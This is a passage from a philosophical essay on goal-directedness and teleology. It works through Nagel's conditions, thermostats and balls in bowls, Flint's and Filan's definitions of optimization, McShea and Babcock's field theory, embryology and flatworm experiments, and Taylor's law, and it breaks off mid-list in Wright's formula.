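In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by how a system's parts are organised, and he defended this account again in lectures in 1977. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains why he preferred this definition. Nagel didn't think goal-directedness could always depend on intentions, because a tadpole turning into a frog contains nothing much like a desire to be a frog. He also rejected Mayr's view that it depends on an inner program, mainly because we can tell which processes are goal-directed without being able to observe the program. Okasha objects that this confuses how we recognise something with what makes it what it is. This seems right, since doctors could recognise measles long before anyone knew about the virus.

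Nagel required persistence, plasticity and a further condition about independence. A house with a thermostat shows how they work. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21, so the goal-state is any temperature from 19 to 21. The heater warms the room by 3 degrees an hour. The room also loses a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures every hour. If *T* is the temperature of the room, *O* is the temperature outside, and *h* is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, the room's temperature changes at a rate of

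3*h* − 0.1(*T* − *O*) degrees an hour.

The house shows plasticity because the room reaches the goal-state whether it starts too cold or too warm. When it is 5 degrees outside, a room that starts at 12 degrees takes about 3.6 hours to warm to 19, and one that starts at 25 takes about 2.2 hours to cool to 21.

The house also shows persistence. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater runs half the time. If the outside temperature falls to −5, the heater runs about five-sixths of the time, and the room still stays between 19 and 21. But below −11 degrees outside, the heater can't keep the room at 19 even if it never switches off.

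Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's independence condition, which requires that, within certain limits, any value of one variable governing the system be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. In a room at 15 degrees, the laws of physics allow the heater to be on or off, and only the thermostat ensures that it is on.

The ball is supposed to fail this condition. If we know that it is 3 centimetres up one side of the bowl, we also know the force pulling it back, and there seems to be nothing we could disconnect to make its position and the force vary separately. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure and traces it to Sommerhoff, who also needed something like it because the place where we release a ball determines both how far it has to go and the force that takes it there.

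### The ball comes back too

Without the independence condition, the ball counts as goal-directed, since it reaches the bottom from any point inside the bowl and returns there when we flick it. A pendulum that slows down and stops also qualifies, as do many other things. Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*. Nagel admitted that, without some further condition, "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would therefore be useless. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* describes Nagel using a related point against people who thought biology needed its own kind of explanation. He pointed out that physicists look for stability in mechanical systems much as biologists look for persistence in organisms.

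A stronger version of the objection compares two identical carts on tracks. A spring pulls the first cart back toward the middle of its track with a force of 10 newtons for every metre it has moved away. The second cart has a sensor that measures its distance from the middle and a motor that pushes it back with the same force at each distance. If the friction is the same, the two carts will move in the same way from every starting point and after every push. The cart with the motor uses negative feedback, like the torpedo, while the cart with the spring is like the ball in a bowl. A definition that depends only on how the carts' positions change can't count one as goal-directed and not the other.

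### Can independent variables exclude the ball?

Bedau tried several readings of Nagel's condition. On one, a goal-directed system only needs at least two independent variables. A simple pendulum fails this test, but one whose weight hangs from a rubber band passes, because the band's length changes with the air temperature, which doesn't depend on gravity. Most real pendulums have some complication like this, so the condition excludes hardly any of them.

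Having two independent forces that restore a system to the same state isn't enough to make it goal-directed. Bedau's example of a system with two such forces is the body's control of the water in the blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out and the muscles release water into the blood. But if we put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel weight, gravity and the magnet both pull the weight back to its lowest point, and the pendulum still has no goal. Requiring the forces to work together would rule out the blood too, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water level and not to each other.

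Nagel seems to have wanted the disturbance to be independent of the correction. But a system with a goal works because its corrections match the disturbances. While our thermostat is working, for example, a room at 15 degrees can't have its heater off. Nagel therefore asked whether the two would be independent if the system's own arrangements did not link them. His example was the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If we detach the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position.

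Bedau replies that the bowl, like the governor, links the correction to the disturbance only while it is intact. If we smash the bowl, a ball pushed away from the centre doesn't come back. The surface slopes upward 3 centimetres from the centre because somebody made a bowl, and no law of physics requires that slope. Bedau's argument seems decisive against the condition as Nagel stated it.

### Can feedback exclude it?

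We can cut the thermostat's wire without damaging the heater or the thermometer, but we can't make a similar cut in the bowl, because the same slope both detects the ball's position and pushes the ball back. We could therefore require negative feedback in a strict sense of a goal-directed system, with one part that registers the error and another that corrects it. This would distinguish the cart with the motor from the cart with the spring, and the torpedo from the ball.

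Requiring feedback would exclude some movements that have a goal, such as a snake's strike, which has no feedback while it is under way. Okasha reports that Mayr didn't think feedback was essential either. Mayr accepted that feedback makes a process more precise, but he thought a process is goal-directed because of the program that starts it.

"Feedback" in the loose sense applies to the ball as well, since its position affects the force on it and the force then changes its position. Only the strict sense excludes the ball. Using the strict sense has another drawback, because we have to look at a system's parts to know whether it has feedback in that sense, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had expressly left internal structure out of their method.

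### Does the torpedo's fuel make the difference?

The ball gets its energy from whoever lifts it up the side of the bowl, while the torpedo carries its own fuel. By Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition, the ball is therefore passive and can't be purposeful. But they also count a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, and a gull that soars back to its nest on the wind is surely pursuing a goal.

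We might instead require that a system use energy, from any source, to correct itself. This includes the gull, but also a table-tennis ball hovering in a hairdryer's airstream. The ball drifts back to the middle of the stream when we nudge it, and it falls if we turn off the hairdryer.

In 2022, Francis Heylighen included energy in a more general account of goal-directedness. He identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, so the system has to keep using energy to stay there. The system compensates for any disturbance that leaves it inside the attractor's basin. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium, so it has no goal. A living body has to use energy to stay warmer and more orderly than its surroundings, so it may have one. But the hovering ball is also far from equilibrium. Heylighen requires some autonomy or agency too, which may exclude the ball, but then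 the ball would be excluded because it lacks agency, not because of how it uses energy.

The people who developed the theory of feedback were less interested in energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes energy as "immaterial" to the problem, because the circuit carried information. This suggests combining the two requirements, so that a weak signal about the error controls a much larger supply of energy. In a torpedo, the faint sound of a ship's propellers controls a powerful motor. In a house, a small thermometer controls a boiler. What a gull sees controls how it uses the wind. Neither the bowl nor the hairdryer works like this, because no separate signal controls the force that corrects the ball.

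This is probably the best way to exclude the ball, although we still have to look inside the system. It also counts the float in a toilet cistern as goal-directed, which seems acceptable, because if a torpedo has a goal, it is hard to see why a cistern shouldn't have a very simple one.

### Is the ball slightly goal-directed?

McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept the ball as a very simple case of goal-directedness. In their wider theory about fields, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and persistence and plasticity are signs of it, not its definition. They can therefore say that the torpedo is much more goal-directed than the ball without drawing a line between them.

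Okasha gives this view some support. He points out that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which things have goals and used those judgements to test their theories. If goal-directedness isn't a single natural kind, our feeling that a marble has no goal may be weak evidence.

Bedau has a better objection, based on malfunctions. Suppose our thermostat jams with the heater on while it is 5 degrees outside. The room will settle at 35 degrees from any starting temperature, and it will return to 35 if we open a window for a while. If persistence and plasticity are enough for goal-directedness, the broken thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 35 and works perfectly. Most of us would say that it is failing to keep the room at 20. Calling the ball slightly goal-directed doesn't answer this objection, because the broken system is very persistent and plastic.

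Bedau also rejected the idea that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains, because undiscovered animals have goals that no person cares about, and a marble doesn't gain a goal when somebody cares very much about it. He concluded that any successful account of goals must include value. If he is right, 35 degrees isn't the thermostat's goal because nothing is good about that temperature, though we would also need to explain a burglar alarm that a burglar has rewired.

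Choosing a scale is also difficult. If we measure goal-directedness by the size of the basin, a boulder in a valley ten kilometres wide counts as more goal-directed than a torpedo with a range of five kilometres.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint suggested a different scale while trying to define optimization for AI safety research. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Each configuration covers the whole system, which for builders putting up a house includes the builders, the bricks and the site. If we knock down a wall overnight, the system still moves toward a finished house, because the builders will put the wall back.

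Flint also uses a computer program that finds the square root of two. It makes a guess *x* and works out the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of two. It then moves the guess slightly downhill and repeats. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393. If we change the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.354, and the program still reaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give the wrong answer if we changed their numbers partway through.

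Flint counts every number the computer can store as a starting point from which the program reaches its target, but this isn't quite right. From a first guess of −1, the program finds −1.414 instead, and from exactly 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero. Finding a system's basin includes finding the starting points from which it doesn't reach its target.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, but a weak one. Flint imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier on the slope will stop the ball alone, but a good robot will lift it over. Flint therefore measures *robustness* by how many kinds of disturbance a system can handle, as well as how large they can be. This is better than measuring the basin alone, and it ranks the torpedo above the ball. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they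 all end up. Neither is a satellite, which stays in its new orbit when something pushes it out of the old one.

Most earlier accounts began with a thing that has a goal and described how it deals with its surroundings. Flint starts with the whole system and then asks whether we can divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. We can easily divide the robot and the ball this way, but not a tree. A tree grows toward its full size even after losing branches, and it can grow back from a stump, but no part of it optimizes the rest.

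Flint's other measure, *retargetability*, is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else. Without the robot, we would have to reshape the valley to make the ball roll to a different place. The torpedo also differs from the ball in the bowl in this way, since a small change to the torpedo's circuits could make it follow another sound.

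A review of Flint's essay argues that the essay's definition adds little to the idea of an attractor. A system that stays inside the attractor's basin after a disturbance will reach the attractor anyway, so the definition doesn't need to mention disturbances separately. The reviewer also thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without a requirement to learn, global warming would belong in the same class as a dangerous AI, because both keep moving in one direction.

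The comparison between the basin and the target also depends on what we include in the system. Suppose we add a hundred lamps to the house with the thermostat, each with a timer that turns it off. The lamps can start in any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, but they always end up all off. The target is now a far smaller part of the basin, although the thermostat is no better at keeping the house warm.

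### Filan's bottle cap

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* had already shown how easily a definition of optimization can include too much. It discussed the idea that a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist. By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, because the water would soon be lost without the cap. But the cap is only a rigid piece of plastic that somebody else designed for that purpose. Filan credited Abram Demski with this example and gave his own liver as another. He couldn't earn any money without it, but it isn't trying to increase his bank balance.

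Flint replied that a capped bottle just stays as it is. The target is for all the water to be inside, and the system reaches it only from starting points where the water is inside already. If we move one molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back. As for the liver, Flint thought that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that we can't always pick out one part as the optimizer. Asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

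This deals with the cap but doesn't really answer the question about the liver. The robot moves the ball, not the other way around, so we may reasonably ask why the liver is different from the person who earns the money.

One reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent cap that could manufacture whatever it needed to stay on the bottle. It would stay on in a huge range of circumstances, including many in which somebody was trying to remove it, while an ordinary cap would stay on in only a few. Another reader proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and choose between them in a way that tends to improve it. An ordinary cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and can act in only one way. The liver responds to the blood but not to its owner's bank account, so by this definition it doesn't optimize the bank account. Sommerhoff's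 definition would also exclude the cap, because the cap does the same thing whichever way the bottle tips.

Filan later showed, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the definition he had attacked also leaves out genuine optimizers. He borrowed a kind of example that philosophers use in arguments about moral responsibility. To make a similar example with the thermostat, suppose a caretaker is ready to work the heater by hand if the thermostat fails. The room would be just as warm without the thermostat, but at the moment the thermostat is controlling the heater.

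Filan thought a good definition would refer to how a system works inside, so that we could tell whether a program was an optimizer before running it. In a later review of his post, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one. *Defining optimization* likewise reports that there is no accepted formal definition, and adds that having one might still not let us tell in practice whether a system is an optimizer. We can often tell already with simple machines. Someone who took a homing torpedo apart could trace the wires from its listening device to its rudder without putting it in the water, but it is much less clear what they should look for in a tree.

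## Does the direction come from outside the system or from within it?

A homing torpedo steers by the noise of a ship's propellers, which spreads through the water around it. Taking the torpedo apart would show how it steers but not where the ship is. McShea and Babcock, who count a ball in a bowl as slightly goal-directed, believe everything with a goal gets its direction in much the same way, from something larger that surrounds it.

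In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) propose an answer to the old puzzle of how a future end can direct a present movement: "The riddle in time is solved by extension in space." If a field already covers every place the mover might stray to, it can correct the mover there, and nothing in the future has to act on it.

### A thing inside a field

McShea and Babcock's *field theory* involves three levels. The middle level is the goal-directed entity, such as a bacterium swimming toward food. The upper level is the field, a larger physical structure that surrounds the entity, such as the gradient of food in the water. The lower level consists of the mechanisms inside the entity, such as the molecules that detect the food and the motors that drive the bacterium's tails. The field directs the bacterium, and the mechanisms enable it to respond.

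The bacterium is within the gradient but is not part of it. Babcock and McShea think philosophers of science have neglected this "within" relation because they usually explain what a whole does by the parts inside it. That kind of explanation works for a toaster, but it is incomplete for a young sunflower turning to follow the sun, because the sun is not one of the sunflower's parts.

Being within a field is supposed to explain both persistence and plasticity. A bacterium that drifts off course is still in the gradient, so it can recover, which is persistence. It can also start from anywhere the gradient reaches, which is plasticity. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) compares two watches. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until somebody resets it. A watch that takes the time from its owner's phone corrects itself anywhere within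 range of the signal.

McShea and Babcock also point out that "inside" and "outside" mean little until we say inside or outside what. A chemical gradient across an embryo is inside the embryo but outside each of the cells it guides. A cell is part of the mechanism of its tissue and also a field for the genes within it. So they claim that whatever guides a thing is larger than that thing and surrounds it, not that all guidance comes from outside the organism. Wheeler also held that wholes govern what lies in them, but his apple was part of the gravitational system, whereas the bacterium isn't part of the gradient.

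### Turtles, beetles and caribou

Some sea turtles come back to nest on the beach where they hatched, and they use the earth's magnetic field to find it. In 2004 Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues tested how young green turtles from the Florida coast use this field. They tethered each turtle in a pool surrounded by electric coils. The turtles swam south when the coils reproduced the magnetic field found about 340 kilometres to the north, and north when the coils reproduced the field found the same distance to the south. In both cases, they swam in the direction that would have taken them home from the place whose field the coils reproduced.

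Nobody could have predicted those directions from the turtles' nerves alone, so the earth's magnetic field adds something to an account of the mechanisms. But the field doesn't single out any beach. A turtle from Florida and one from Costa Rica might meet in the same water, in the same magnetic field, and need to swim in different directions to get home. Each must carry something that makes one set of magnetic conditions count as home.

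The dung beetle's goal is less like a place. It shapes a ball of dung and rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before another beetle can steal it. In 2013 Marie Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with small caps that hid the night sky, and the beetles wandered. In a planetarium, beetles kept their course equally well under the full starry sky and under the Milky Way alone.

Babcock and McShea argue that no mechanism inside the beetle could keep it on course alone. If the beetle performed a stored series of leg movements, one bump would spoil its course, as it did for the clockwork machine on the board of twenty-five squares. That seems right. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they name polarised light as the beetle's guide, and many dung beetles do steer by polarised light from the sun or moon. But the beetle is getting away from the pile whether it steers by polarised light or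 by the Milky Way, so its goal doesn't depend on which field it uses. The Milky Way also doesn't show which way leads away from the dung. Beetles under the same sky roll off in different directions, and the sky helps each one keep to its own.

Caribou are a harder case, and Babcock and McShea chose them for that reason. Mosquitoes often drive the herds' movements. Babcock and McShea argue that the whole mosquito population surrounds a caribou, although a single mosquito is much smaller and doesn't. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh roughly 44,000 tonnes, and they may take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The herd moves toward places with fewer mosquitoes, as a cell might move along a chemical gradient.

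The "mosquito field" explains why the herd drifts one way rather than another, which we couldn't learn by studying a single bite. Even so, a caribou responds only to the mosquitoes that reach it. If it walks on whenever the biting gets worse and lingers when the biting eases, it will tend to end up where there are fewer mosquitoes, and the distant ones needn't affect it. The field is the arrangement of these local causes across the tundra. A description of the caribou's insides leaves out that arrangement, but it would be included in a wider description that also covered the insects and the tundra. A believer in mechanisms seems free to give that wider description.

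### Half an embryo, a whole larva

It is easy to find something outside a turtle that guides it, but much harder to see what guides an embryo as it grows from a single cell into an animal with its parts in roughly the right places.

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. This suggested that each cell contained the machinery for its own part of the body. Three years later, Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells came apart, expecting them to grow into half-larvae. Instead, separated cells grew into complete larvae, smaller than usual.

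Driesch concluded that what a cell becomes depends on its position in the whole, because the same cell could form half a larva or all of one. He couldn't see how a machine could do this. Cutting a sewing machine in two doesn't produce two small sewing machines. He eventually decided that something non-physical must direct the embryo, and he called it *entelechy*, a word from Aristotle. This made him the best-known vitalist of the twentieth century.

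His experiment was sound, although its result doesn't hold for every animal. When the first two cells of a sea squirt embryo are separated, each forms roughly half a larva. The weak step in his argument was assuming that a physical system must have a separate part for each job. Around 1920, several embryologists, including Alexander Gurwitsch and Paul Weiss, began to describe regions of the embryo as fields, in which a cell's position affects what it becomes. Researchers now call these *morphogenetic fields*.

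A simple gradient shows how such a field might work. Suppose a row of twelve cells contains a chemical that is strongest at the front and falls evenly to nothing at the back. Cells with more than two-thirds of the full strength form the head, cells with less than one-third form the tail, and the rest form the trunk. Lewis Wolpert proposed a scheme of this kind in 1969. Now suppose we cut the row in half and keep the front six cells.

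| | Head cells | Trunk cells | Tail cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve cells | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Front six, with the old gradient | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Front six, with a new full gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the chemical spreads out again from full strength at one end to nothing at the other, the half-row forms a small, complete animal. The cells follow the same rule as before, and nothing non-physical is involved. But the gradient re-forms this way only if something makes the cut end behave like a back end. Otherwise, the half-row forms an animal with a large head and no tail.

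Biologists have found gradients that work partly like this. In 1988 Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard studied the protein Bicoid, which is most concentrated at the front of a fruit-fly embryo. When mothers had extra copies of the Bicoid gene, their embryos contained more of the protein and the boundary of the head formed further back. This shift is what we would expect if the gradient helps to place the body parts.

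Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use cases like these to argue against the idea that genes guide development. Genes make the chemicals, they argue, but the genes in a cell hold no information about where that cell is in the embryo. Guiding development by genes alone would be like programming a self-driving car with every turn for every possible trip. Yet Babcock and McShea also say that whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat depends mainly on its genes. So a gradient may determine where a head will form, but the kind of head depends mostly on the genes.

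### Flatworms that keep two heads

Babcock and McShea take their best modern description of a field from the biologist Michael Levin, who emphasises that the influences on any point in a field are not confined to that point. Their main example comes from his work on planarian flatworms. If we cut off a planarian's head and tail, the remaining trunk normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back.

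In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues soaked such trunks for a few days in octanol, which blocks the channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the trunks grew a head at each end. These worms grew two heads again when the researchers later cut them in plain water. Most of the other treated worms looked normal, but about a quarter of those also grew two heads when cut in plain water.

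The apparently normal worms had the usual tissues, and the genes that mark front and back were active in the usual places, but the pattern of voltage across the body was different. When the researchers altered the voltages with another drug, they could get worms to regrow with one head again. The original treatment had changed the form to which the worms returned after an injury, even though their DNA was the same.

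The goal-state had changed, and the worms were persistent toward the new one. This shows that two worms with the same genes, in the same water, can repair themselves toward different forms. Genes still play a part, since the voltages depend on pumps and channels that cells build from genetic instructions.

The two-headed worms also raise a difficulty for another claim in *An externalist teleology*. Babcock and McShea write that natural selection shapes the fields inside an embryo, so the ultimate guidance still comes from the organism's surroundings. That may be true of worms with one head, but a few days in octanol produced the two-headed form, and there is no reason to think that selection ever favoured it.

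### How persistent is a bacterium?

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we should be able to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed separate measures of persistence and plasticity. They define persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the mover closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. A mover that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, and divide 1 by the slope of the line. A mover that always goes straight there scores 1. If each extra metre of distance adds two metres to the path, the score is 0.5. This is narrower than plasticity in the usual sense, because it measures how directly something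 reaches the goal.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to *Escherichia coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily toward one end. These bacteria swim in a line, tumble, and set off again in a random direction, so they can't steer straight for food, but they swim for longer when the concentration is rising. In one typical stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves (52 per cent) went toward the higher concentration, against 50 per cent expected by chance, so the persistence was only 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line.

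They then hid a source of heat under a metal plate marked with a grid and asked a person to find it with one fingertip. The person did this forty times, and on average began to feel the heat when it was about four squares away, or ten centimetres. At between three and four squares, 85 of 120 moves were in the right direction. Chance would have produced 44 per cent, so the persistence was

(0.708 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) = 0.48

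It was lower between four and twelve squares away, ranging from 0.09 to 0.26. The person's plasticity over the whole search was 0.18, well below the bacteria's.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two parts, which can vary separately. They don't conclude that people are less plastic than bacteria, because the two tasks were so different. The numbers support the conclusion they do draw, though the plasticity scores are shaky. Lee and McShea counted only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which probably left out many of the longest paths. They thought this was unlikely to bias the result, but long paths are more likely to be cut off when the bacterium starts farther away, and losing them would make the bacteria look more direct than they were. The person also had to move along the grid lines. From a source three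 squares across and four up, the straight distance is five squares but the shortest permitted path is seven, so even a perfect searcher would usually score below 1.

The persistence score has a different problem, which is that it penalizes detours. When the planner on our board steps south from D4 to get round the walls, it moves away from the sugar, and this lowers its score under Lee and McShea's formula. Such a measure could rate Romeo below a less resourceful lover who kept pushing at the wall.

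Feeling the heat clearly made the person's moves more accurate, as field theory predicts. But the person was already looking for the source before feeling any heat, sometimes by systematically covering new parts of the plate, so the search was directed at the source before heat could guide it.

### Organisms that maintain themselves

Other philosophers of biology look for goals in the way an organism keeps itself alive. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich developed this view in 2017 using the idea of a *constraint*, something that channels a process without being used up by it. Blood vessels, for example, constrain the flow of blood. An organism's constraints depend on one another. The vessels need the heart to pump blood through them, and the heart needs the oxygen that the blood brings.

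Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence *closure*. The organism's activity helps maintain the parts that carry it out, so that activity is one reason the organism still exists. They identify the organism's goal with its continued existence. This gives us a standard for failure, which Bedau found missing from accounts based on persistence and plasticity. A heart that settles into a useless flutter is failing, even if the flutter is stable, because the organism can't survive it.

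But many goals, such as Romeo's, have nothing to do with staying alive. Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama therefore look for the goals of behaviour in the organisation of sensing and acting, as well as in the needs of the body. For Barandiaran, a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that lasts because the animal keeps repeating it, much as a path across a field lasts because people keep walking on it. Habits can support or disrupt one another, so an action can go wrong by disrupting the animal's habits without threatening its life. It is less clear how this would apply to something a person sets out to do for the first time.

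McShea and Babcock give another reason for thinking that self-maintenance is too narrow. An embryo preserves itself but also turns into something new. They also think that hurricanes have goals despite lacking closure. A hurricane forms in a mass of warm, moist air that it didn't produce, and recovers from small disturbances while that air lasts.

The two sides also disagree about the role of the environment. According to *Agency as Internal Control*, Alvaro Moreno and Mossio describe the environment as triggering a bacterium's movement toward food, while Babcock and McShea hold that it guides the bacterium. "Guides" seems the better word, because a trigger, like a starting pistol, only begins a movement, and the gradient keeps affecting the bacterium's movement after every tumble.

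Babcock and McShea conclude from this that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient, because nothing outside it is controlling where it goes. It will eventually starve there, and they accept that agency in this sense isn't always good for an organism. But the bacterium also finds new gradients by swimming and tumbling, and it would find much less food if it stopped swimming whenever it lost a gradient. As with the person at the metal plate, the search seems to be part of pursuing the goal, and it is hard to describe in field theory.

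In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) argues that field theory treats too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes *terminal* processes, which end in increasing entropy (roughly, disorder), from *targeted* ones, which use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. A ball that settles in a bowl undergoes a terminal process, as its energy of motion turns into heat. A living thing uses such processes to maintain its own organisation. He adds that living things generate their own sources of guidance, so they are directed toward themselves as well as being directed by outside fields.

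The distinction separates the ball from the bacterium. It is harder to apply to a hurricane, which keeps its shape for days but does so by releasing the ocean's heat faster. It also doesn't help much with the torpedo, which corrects its course well but does nothing to maintain itself. Even if we say that the torpedo gets its goal from the people who built it, we still need to explain what it has in common with the bacterium.

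### What isn't a field?

In their 2021 paper, Babcock and McShea count any physical structure as a field if it is larger than something else and encloses it. The wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside. The laws and customs that govern buying a packet of gum form a field for the customer. They defend this breadth by saying that "mechanism" is just as broad a term, which is fair. A broad term does no harm as long as the claims made with it could still turn out to be false.

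Babcock and McShea's central claim, that guidance always comes from a surrounding field, looks as if it could be false. Young sunflowers follow the sun westward by day and swing back at night, so that they face east before sunrise, when there is no sunlight to direct them. In 2016 Hagop Atamian and colleagues put sunflowers under a fixed overhead light, and the plants kept up their daily bending for several days. Babcock and McShea mention the plant's internal clock, but stress that the tracking stops when the light stays fixed. It seems just as important that the plants keep bending for several days before they stop, without the sun to direct them.

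They could reply that earlier sunlight set the clock, or that the clock works through some field inside the plant. The first reply allows the field to be in the past, which contradicts the idea that it has to be present wherever the mover strays. The second may be true, but we would need to find that field before we could use it to explain anything.

The same trouble arises with human intentions. Someone who sets out to buy bread still gets to the bakery after several distractions, like McShea's walker on the way to the post office. Babcock and McShea suggest that the desire for bread is literally a field in the brain that is larger than the parts that think and move, and surrounds them. They call the idea speculative in their 2024 paper and admit that "positive support for it is lacking".

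This is a definite claim about anatomy, and some evidence seems to count against it. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to switch on a small group of cells at the base of the mouse's brain. Activating about eight hundred of them was enough to make well-fed mice start eating greedily within minutes. The group is much smaller than the brain areas that control how a mouse finds and eats food, and it doesn't surround them. McShea and Babcock might say that the field is the widespread activity these cells set off. But if any activity that follows from a small local cause can count as a field, it is hard to think of a result that would show there was no field.

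The breadth of the term matters less if we treat field theory as advice about where to look. When a mover keeps returning to its course, it often makes sense to ask what it could be detecting everywhere it goes. Dacke's beetles seem to support this advice.

### One field, two goals

Most things inside a field don't follow it. The Milky Way is above dung beetles, caribou and stones, but only the beetles steer by it. Babcock and McShea accept this and call a field necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. In *Agency as Internal Control* they concede that their theory "offers no predictions regarding whether a given entity will exhibit goal directedness", because that depends on the entity's mechanisms.

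That might be only a small gap. A radio signal also does nothing to a brick, but we still say the signal supplies the music when somebody turns on a radio. The mechanism could likewise let an entity receive a goal that the field provides.

The comparison fails when two things respond to the same field in opposite ways. Suppose we add a second machine to our board that always moves to the neighbouring square with the weakest scent. The scent-follower ends up on E5, beside the sugar, and the new machine ends up on A1, as far from the sugar as possible. The scent is the same for both, and each corner becomes a goal only when we add a machine whose rule leads there.

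Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves toward light when young and, after a genetic switch, away from it. They argue that this involves two goal-directed systems. Light directs the organism's movement, and some other field inside the organism probably directs the switch. This may well be correct, but it means that whether the organism moves toward the light or away from it depends on how the switch is set as well as on the light.

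A field can supply information about which way to go without supplying the goal, and how much information it supplies varies. For the bacterium, the gradient determines where the richest food is, but the bacterium's own machinery makes rich food the goal. For the turtle, even the location of home depends on something the turtle carries with it. For the rats on the honeycomb maze, the whole field depended on memory.

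The flatworm is the best evidence that a field can supply the goal itself. When experimenters changed the worm's pattern of voltage without changing its genes, its cells began rebuilding toward a different body. But that pattern belongs to the worm, so the experiment gives us no reason to reject either Babcock and McShea's view, on which the direction came from outside the cells, or Mossio and Bich's, on which it came from inside the organism.

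## Which goal is a system directed at, and can the goal be absent?

We can see which body a flatworm's cells are building, but it is often harder to tell what a movement is directed at. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties about this for the accounts of Braithwaite and of Rosenblueth and colleagues in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959).

One difficulty is that the goal may not exist. A cat may crouch for an hour at a mouse-hole with no mouse in it. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to guide it the way the sound of a ship's propellers guides a torpedo. A smell left over from last week might keep the cat at the hole, much as a field would, but the cat isn't waiting for a smell.

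Scheffler's other difficulty, that the same behaviour may fit several ends, applies to the reply that the cat would catch a mouse if there were one in the hole. Suppose the cat's owner sometimes rewards its patience with cream. Crouching then leads to a mouse in some circumstances and to cream in others, so each end has a variancy, Braithwaite's term for the set of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal. An hour of crouching also leads to stiff legs in nearly all circumstances, so if the goal were the end with the largest variancy, the cat would be crouching in order to get stiff legs.

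### What is the cat waiting for?

Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the 1943 account) proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that goal-directed behaviour follows a different kind of law. An ordinary law might link a movement to a stimulus. Taylor's law says that a movement occurs because the goal requires it in that situation. When the two walls go up around D4 on the board of twenty-five squares, the planner has to step away from the sugar to reach it, and it does so. Nothing in the future has to act on the planner, because it is already true that reaching the sugar requires this step. We can also check this before the planner moves, so the law isn't empty.

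This works well for the cream. If we put a live mouse behind the stove and a saucer of cream by the back door, the cat has to move one way to reach the mouse and another to reach the cream, and we can see which way it goes. Stiff legs don't require the cat to go anywhere.

A cat crouching at an empty mouse hole is harder for Taylor to explain. Catching a mouse doesn't require the cat to crouch there, since it can't catch one there whatever it does, so his law seems to predict that the cat will look somewhere else. Taylor could reasonably answer that the behavior of animals and people depends on how they see the situation, but then the cat's view explains much of what the law was supposed to explain. In 1967 the physiologist Denis Noble objected that any situation in which a goal requires a movement can also be described without mentioning the goal, so a law that doesn't mention goals could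 make the same predictions. Even if Noble was right, Taylor's law might be much shorter than the alternative.

Larry Wright looked at why the behaviour occurs at all. According to the formula he defended in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), a creature does *B* for the sake of *G* when:

- *B* tends to bring about *G*;
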